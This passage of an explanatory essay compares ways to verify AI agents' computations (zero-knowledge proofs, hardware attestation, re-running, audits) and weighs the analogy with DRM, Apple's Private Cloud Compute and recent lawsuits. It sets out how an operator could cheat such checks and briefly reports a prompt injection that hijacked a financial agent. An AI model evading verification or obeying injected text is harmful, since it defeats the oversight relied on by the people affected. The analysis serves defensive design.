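For tables with n rows and columns, the ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps, but this test takes about n². If any number in Y is wrong, the test almost always fails, because the operator couldn't predict r. This simple version requires the checker to see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that in roughly these steps:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
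2. Software rewrites the model as additions, multiplications and table look-ups on whole numbers.
3. The operator runs this version and commits to the intermediate results.
4. The checker poses random questions about the committed numbers. An honest operator's answers fit together, whereas a cheat would have had to guess the questions before committing.
5. The operator masks its answers with random numbers, so that they reveal nothing else about the weights.
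6. The checker confirms that the answers agree with the commitments, the prompt and the output.

Software usually derives the questions from a hash of the commitments, so the operator can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

The cost is still high:

| System | Model size | What it proves | Time to make the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkTorch | 7 billion parameters | One token | 2,646 seconds | Karvonen and colleagues |
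| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Binding Agent ID | 7 billion | One interaction | About 120 seconds | Zhou |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of a run | 1,259 seconds | Lim and Yong |

These figures cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Checking a proof is much faster than making one, and takes about four seconds for zkLLM. Zhou's own proof takes less than a second to make, but it shows only that two texts match, and a trusted service has to do the re-run.

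Ong and colleagues multiplied zkLLM's proving time for one pass by 2,000 and estimated that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take weeks. That estimate is probably too high. Lim and Yong (2026) found in *Seal, Then Sample* that proving time depends mainly on the model's weights. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. They also proved twelve requests together in 181.9 seconds, or about 15 seconds each.

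The 70-billion-parameter result takes less computation than a full proof because it leaves most of the run unproved. The operator commits to the whole run, then proves the parts at the beginning and end and three chosen at random from the other 161. If just one of those 161 parts is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. The random choice must come from a source the operator doesn't control, after the operator has committed. Otherwise the operator could keep trying new commitments until the sample missed the false part, and on a small model each try took 12.5 milliseconds. The prototype also doesn't mask its answers, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof.

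Rewriting a model to use only whole numbers changes it slightly. In tests by Lim and Yong, the rewritten version ranked the same next token first as the original did about 85% of the time. An operator that serves the original but proves a run of the rewritten version has therefore proved a different computation from the one that produced the customer's output.

A commitment identifies a specific set of weights but not the name of the model. Anyone can check whether a commitment matches an open model, but for a closed model, someone with access to the weights has to vouch for the match.

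Some of these systems also have a secret that could leak. The prototype's proofs rely on public numbers that somebody generates once, and whoever generates them may learn a trapdoor that lets them forge proofs. Lim and Yong used test numbers and say that a real service would need numbers from a properly authenticated ceremony. A leaked trapdoor would resemble the leaked HDCP master key, since it would affect every proof that relied on those numbers, but the operator's hardware never needs to contain the trapdoor.

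The mathematics could also fail, because it rests on unproven assumptions. Zhou's scheme assumes that nobody can forge its signatures or find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and its zero-knowledge version also assumes that certain other problems are hard to solve. An efficient way to forge signatures would undermine hardware attestation too. Re-running and outside audits would suffer less because they compare outputs directly, but a checker still needs hashes or signatures to know that nobody has altered the records.

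### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can show | What people must trust | Cost | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A genuine machine loaded this code and returned this output | The chip makers and whoever can reach the machine | About 3% to 38% slower in published tests | Anyone with the reference value |
| Re-running | The approved model gives this output, within a tolerance | The recorded inputs and the checker's copy of the model | Another run for each check, often faster than the original | Anyone with the weights and, for random output, the seed |
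| Outside audit | The service generally behaves like the advertised model | The comparison service, and that the provider doesn't treat audits differently | Under $0.05 for 250 questions | Any customer |
| SVIP | The provider ran the advertised model on the prompt | The platform and its secrets | Under 0.01 seconds per request | The platform's customers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output | The mathematics, any one-time set-up and whoever identifies the model | Minutes or more for large models | Anyone with the commitment and the proof |

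Re-running looks like the best value for the monthly invoice if the model is open. The company could repeat every approval before paying, without relying on the operator's hardware. For a closed model, it would have to fall back on attestation or wait until proofs require less computation.

No method in the table would expose a false invoice. A re-run uses the same recorded invoice, so the model would probably approve it again. A proof would show only that the right model had approved it. Neither an outside audit nor SVIP would check whether the cleaning took place. In Zhou's scheme, the sender signs each input, but that only stops the operator from changing the record later.

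## How far the comparison with copy protection holds

Anyone who knows what happened to DVD, Blu-ray and SGX might expect the attestation of AI agents to go the same way. The pessimist's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proof depends on a secret in hardware that its holder controls.
2. Some holder will extract the secret.
3. One extraction serves everyone who wants to cheat.
4. So attestation will fail as copy protection did.

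An optimist has to reject at least one of the premises. Each of them is true of some attested systems and false of others.

### Who holds the hardware

A data-centre operator has more to lose by defeating attestation than a film buyer has by breaking copy protection. The buyer risks little by doing so at home, as one of perhaps a million customers whom the studio can't name, while the operator is a company with an address, clients who can sue it and a reputation that brings in business.

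Schneier explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In copy protection, the customer at home runs the chip and also wants the data. In a hosted AI service, a cloud provider can run the chip, while a chip maker secures it and the provider's client controls the data. The provider then has little to gain by extracting a key used to attest somebody else's agent.

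Servers are also easier to attest than home computers. In *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, Cyberax (2025) points out that nobody can calculate in advance which measurements an arbitrary PC should produce. A TPM can show only that the PC is running the same software as at some earlier time. That is enough for a company laptop, because the company installs the software on a clean machine. A determined cheat at home can tamper with the PC during installation, so there is no clean state to compare with. Servers in a data centre are more like company laptops, because one organisation sets up many similar machines from a known starting point.

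But that organisation is the operator, which may be the party under suspicion. A contractor that would lose its government contract if it admitted using a banned model has a motive to cheat. If it runs its own data centre, it also has the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail need, much as the customer at home does. The contractor's reputation offers some reassurance, because it has more to lose than a film pirate. But if that were enough for the government, it could have accepted the contractor's signed logs without attestation.

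The first premise is therefore weakest when an independent company hosts the machine and a proof of location confirms this. A relying party with enough bargaining power can insist on both.

### How likely an extraction is

The second premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that somebody extracts the key from one particular device in a year, and N the number of devices. If the devices are independent of one another, the chance that every key stays safe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one extraction is:

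1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Number of devices | Chance of at least one extraction in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | About 63% |
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 1% |

A film format with a million players is therefore almost certain to lose a key, while an organisation with 100 servers will probably keep its keys for many years. On these numbers, the optimist seems to have the better case for AI agents.

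But the optimist's case depends on what N counts. If a verifier accepts any genuine chip of a certain make, N is the number of such chips in the world, including second-hand ones, not just those in the operator's racks. The SGX.Fail group joined Secret Network with an ordinary PC bought for the purpose. Android phones have the same weakness, and people have used keys leaked from poorly protected models to pass Google's checks on other phones. An organisation with 100 servers gets the 1% only if the verifier accepts those 100 machines and no others.

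Breaks are not independent either. Machines of the same model share the same flaws, and one owner may decide what happens to all 100 servers. In the extreme case, any break that works on one of a million devices works on all of them, so the chance of a break is no higher than for a single device, but a break exposes every device. Where devices share flaws, the formula can therefore overstate the chance of a first break and leave out how much damage would follow. The value of p also changes over time, rising when equipment gets cheaper, as happened before TEE.fail, and when a system protects something worth stealing.

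Microsoft's Xbox One console, launched in 2013, is evidence for both sides. Its owners could do what they liked with it at home, and hackers had already broken its two predecessors in many ways. But it took more than 12 years for anyone to hack it properly, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). At a 2026 conference, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a hardware attack that he said "cannot be patched". The attack is very difficult, requires several modifications to the console and works only on the 2013 model.

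The console's protection held up against its owners for longer than most servers stay in use, but it was eventually broken, and Microsoft can't repair the consoles already sold. That delay isn't a good guide to how long today's servers will hold up. Microsoft designed the whole console and decided what software could run on it, whereas a server combines parts from several makers and runs what its owner installs. Researchers have already taken keys from fully updated servers.

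AI may raise p by making it easier to work out how a program functions. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the website decomp.dev announced its closure on 15 October 2026. Its members rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs. The site's administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work so easy that anyone with an AI subscription can produce a basic version of a game for another platform, though Encounter called many of the results "half-baked".

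Tools that rebuild a program's source code are a bigger problem for copy protection than for attestation. DRM often relies on a program being hard for outsiders to understand, as Denuvo does. Attestation needs only the key to stay secret, and many attested programs are already open source. Rebuilding source code doesn't extract a key from a chip, but it could help attackers find flaws in firmware and in closed programs that run inside TEEs, and some attacks on attestation keys need only software. Outside researchers can also use these tools to check an operator's closed software.

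### What one extraction is worth to everyone else

Once a film leaks, anyone can use a copy, and the studio can't recall the copies. A stolen attestation key works only until verifiers stop accepting it. They will soon do so if the thief publishes it, so the thief has a reason not to share it, whereas a pirate loses nothing by uploading a film. One stolen key is therefore unlikely to serve a million people, though a thief who keeps it private may escape notice for a long time.

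Bank cards are the best precedent for optimism about attesting agents' actions. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), a talk given to the industry that makes and uses TEEs, compares today's agents with magnetic-stripe cards, which criminals cloned on a large scale until chips with protected keys replaced them. The chip system works even though cardholders control the hardware. One reason is that each card's key gives access to a single account, so a cardholder who extracted it could spend only their own money. The bank also knows every card it has issued and can cancel one without affecting the rest.

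An attested server has those advantages only if the verifier keeps a list of individual machines. Otherwise, the server's key can be used to attest to any program on anyone's behalf. The comparison also covers only part of what goes wrong with agents. The talk lists several incidents and states that none of the agents involved could prove what code it was running. In one incident, the memo on a €0.01 bank transfer hijacked a financial agent. Proof of the agent's code would not have prevented this, because the attack was a prompt injection.

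The pessimist can also fairly reply that revoking a key does not remove the flaw that exposed it. If the extraction method is public and the equipment is cheap, a cheat whose key stops working can buy another server and extract a new key from it. To stop this, verifiers would have to reject every chip of that model, and honest operators would have to replace their hardware.

Revocation also can't undo decisions already made. If somebody forges approvals for the cleaning firm's invoice and the company takes two months to find out, it has already paid $4,800 twice. It can reject the next forgery, but it has to recover the money by other means. It may also be unable to tell which earlier approvals were genuine. A trustworthy date on each quote would help only if somebody could establish when the theft happened. When Nikon revoked every certificate for its signing service, honest photographers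 lost their proof too.

The company can limit its losses in advance by capping each payment and repeating a sample of the agent's decisions on another machine. A studio has no equivalent for a film already on the darknet.

The pessimist's comparison with copy protection is accurate for attested systems that guard lasting secrets, such as private messages or the weights of a closed model. Once somebody has copied these secrets, revoking a key can't undo the copying, just as it can't for a film. Secret Network's users discovered this. When the same hardware only attests to actions, a break causes damage only until somebody discovers it and revokes the key.

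Attestation therefore doesn't have to fail as copy protection did. The comparison holds for a system that accepts any genuine chip, leaves the chip with a party that has a reason to cheat, and protects something that can't be taken back, but the invoice system could avoid all three conditions.

### When the protection outlives its hardware

Copy protection also failed honest customers, sometimes without any attack. PCs needed SGX to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs with PowerDVD, but Intel dropped SGX from its Core processors, starting with the 11th generation. According to Intel's support page, PCs with those processors can't play the discs.

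CyberLink decided it was "no longer feasible" to support the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows (Brinkmann, 2022, *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*). It advised customers to stay on 7th- to 10th-generation Intel processors, and suggested that they avoid Windows 11 and refuse Intel driver updates, because an update might remove SGX support. Separate disc players and games consoles with disc drives still worked.

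That advice contradicted the usual security rule of installing updates promptly. Attestation was supposed to favour up-to-date machines, but customers had to avoid updates to keep watching their discs. Later that year, the SGX.Fail group showed that a person with extracted keys could play the discs without SGX, so by then the requirement hindered paying customers more than it hindered a capable attacker.

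A company that ties its payments to one maker's attestation takes a similar risk. If the maker withdraws the feature or stops vouching for older chips, the payment system will reject approvals from an agent that has done nothing wrong. The company could reduce the risk by accepting attestation quotes from two kinds of hardware, or by having a person approve invoices while it replaces the servers. People who bought film discs had no such choice, because the studios and their licensing authority set the rules.

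### Who decides what an owner may run

Critics of attestation consider the owner's loss of control a more basic problem than the loss of any single feature. In *Remote Attestation Should Not Be Tolerated*, the programmer lumi argues that somebody has to decide which software is legitimate, and that this is almost never the device's owner. The main example is Google's Play Integrity, which lets an app check whether a phone runs a version of Android that Google approves. Banking and government apps use it most, and they may refuse to run on a different operating system even if it is more secure. According to lumi, a rival scheme called Unified Attestation would only replace Google with another authority.

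The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, have experienced this directly. In the online discussion *It might actually be over*, they say that many Uber and Lyft drivers suddenly had to stop using GrapheneOS when the companies banned it. They also say that EU standards for digital wallets and age checks at first explicitly required Google's Play Integrity. The standards no longer name a method, but the developers expect apps to use Play Integrity anyway.

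The practice is also spreading from apps to websites. Many websites use Google's reCAPTCHA to tell people from bots. Wexler reports in *Apple and Google are bringing hardware attestation to the web* that reCAPTCHA will require a certified iPhone or Android phone for some checks, even when the visitor is using a desktop computer. GrapheneOS calls this anti-competitive.

GrapheneOS accepts some forms of attestation, whereas lumi rejects it altogether. Its *Attestation compatibility guide* asks app makers to use Android's standard hardware attestation, which it describes as much stronger than Play Integrity. An app can then keep its own list of accepted operating systems without consulting Google's servers. This answers part of lumi's objection, because the technology does not require a single authority. But the device's owner still has no say in the app's list, and a small company may find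 it easier to adopt Google's decisions than to maintain its own list.

lumi concedes that attestation might have some legitimate uses, but wants people to object to it entirely because most of its uses are hostile to the device's owner. As with the complaints of 2003, the objection is weaker for a company that has made promises about its server than for a person with a phone.

### A phone that checks the server

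Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, reverses the usual arrangement. The user's device asks the server to attest to its software and sends the request only if the answer is satisfactory. The blog post *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* calls this an inversion, because the service has to prove itself to the user's side. The messaging app Signal did something similar in 2017, when its users' phones checked an SGX enclave before using it to find out which of their contacts had Signal.

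Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why a promise from the operator would not be enough. Administrators of a cloud service need powerful access to fix emergencies, and limiting that access while they use it is very hard. An administrator could accidentally copy private data while backing up a failing server, and criminals try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. Apple therefore publishes the software for every production server. 9to5Mac reported that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running software on a public list.

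This arrangement avoids much of the dispute over control. The user keeps possession of the phone, and attestation restricts the company that runs the server. Most proposals for AI agents work the same way, because they would require an operator to prove something to the people affected by its agent.

The phrase "the user's device decides" still overstates the user's control a little. Apple writes the device's software, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that its devices will trust only PCC software that Apple has approved. A user can't approve a different version or reject one that Apple accepts. Publicity protects the user, because Apple could not switch its servers to harmful software without listing that software where researchers might find it.

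Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that Apple has released only part of the source code. Outsiders also can't rebuild the programs from source and check that the files match, so a measurement identifies a file whose full source nobody outside Apple has read. The researchers had to reverse-engineer the software on Apple's devices. They found that it did use PCC's published protocol, but that Apple's servers behaved differently from the documentation in some respects. For example, the published source code checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a request, but the check did not seem to be switched on. This did not let anyone use the service without authorisation, because a request still needed a second, valid token, but someone who had read only the source code would have believed that the check was running.

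The device's owner also has little control over where tasks run. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software determines in the background whether a task goes to PCC, without notifying the user, and that no setting keeps all tasks on the device.

Apple also uses outside auditors. Its report on its controls over the system that provisions PCC, with Ernst & Young as the auditor, covers the year to 30 April 2026 (Apple, 2026). An audit can cover how people handle the machines, which attestation quotes do not record, but users have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

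In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, for work that includes agents using tools. Two of its precautions address the pessimist's premises. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service, which limits N to the number of machines on the ledger. It also requires attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak users' data. If an attacker had a 1% chance of defeating each manufacturer's attestation, and the two chances were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 0.01%. The real figure would be higher, because someone with physical access to the machine could try to attack both. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

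### Who would approve the agents

With PCC, Apple chooses the approved software and its own customers have to accept the choice. For AI agents, who should choose depends on who asks for the quote. The company that pays the cleaning firm can decide which agents may approve its invoices, and nobody else has much reason to object. A government can set a list for its contractors, who can challenge the rules or decline the work. It is harder to say who should decide when a large shop or website requires members of the public to use an approved agent.

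In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there at the user's request. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

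According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim because the assistant is a tool that users, not Perplexity, operate. The EFF, which had filed a brief making that argument, welcomed the ruling and noted that Amazon might still have other claims.

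Attestation could give a shop the control that Amazon has so far failed to get under the CFAA. An agent can leave out a label, and the shop then has to work out which visitors are agents. If the shop required every agent to present a quote from an approved build, it could refuse any agent without one, wherever it could tell agents from people. It might do this for good reasons, such as preventing fraud, but the requirement would work equally well for keeping out a competitor's agent. A customer whose agent was refused this way would be in the same position as the drivers who used GrapheneOS, with software that works but isn't on the approved list.

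Shops need not all use the same list of approved agents. Each shop could publish its own criteria and accept any agent that met them, or several independent bodies could approve agents. But if most shops adopted one company's list, that company could decide which agents the public may use. This could happen without anyone breaking the attestation, and better hardware would only make the list harder to evade.

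### The role of anti-circumvention law

Studios could rely on the law as well as technology. Section 1201 of the DMCA bans both circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools for doing so. Many other countries have similar laws based on a 1996 treaty. The DMCA did not stop people from spreading the DVD code, but it let studios and companies such as Denuvo sue people who removed the protection.

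A law against circumvention, like the DMCA, is less necessary for attesting an agent's actions than for copy protection. Someone who forges an approval to get an invoice paid is probably committing fraud, whatever the technique, and a contractor that fakes its attestation quotes breaches its contract. These remedies may also work better than the DMCA did against pirates, because the operator of an agent is often a company with a known address and something to lose.

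The DMCA could matter more when a website uses attestation to control who may read its pages. In July 2026, a US district judge allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims against Perplexity and the data-collection company SerpApi to proceed (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). Reddit alleges that the two companies bypassed SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated access to its search results, to collect snippets of Reddit posts.

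The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't be an access control, because any human visitor can read the same results. The judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open for a home's residents but not for other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The ruling decides only that Reddit's allegations are plausible enough for the case to continue. A California court had dismissed a similar case that Google brought against SerpApi, because Google gave too little detail about its licences.

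By the same reasoning, a site that admits only attested agents could argue that a forged quote circumvents an access control. The Ninth Circuit's decision would not settle that question, since it concerned a different law. A person who modified their own agent to pass as an approved one might then face a copyright claim, even if the agent only read pages the person could have opened by hand. No court in these cases has gone that far. But critics of DRM have long complained that section 1201 protects access controls regardless of what people want to do after bypassing them, and using attestation as an access control could raise the same complaint.

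The law also affects researchers who look for flaws. Most of the evidence about weak attestation comes from people who broke a system, told its makers and published the results. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201, and one existing exemption covers security research. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for another to cover testing whether AI systems are biased, inaccurate or otherwise untrustworthy.

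The Copyright Office refused the exemption, partly because it thought section 1201 did not apply to the usual methods. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, it said that trying to talk a model out of its safeguards, opening a new account after a ban and getting round rate limits are not violations by themselves. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms, not to section 1201.

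The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks section 1201 probably still prohibits researchers from bypassing DRM or encryption to test an AI system for reasons other than security. Someone testing whether an attested agent treats customers unfairly could therefore face more legal risk than someone looking for a way to steal its key, if the test required bypassing the encryption around the agent.

On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or wider exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027 to reply.
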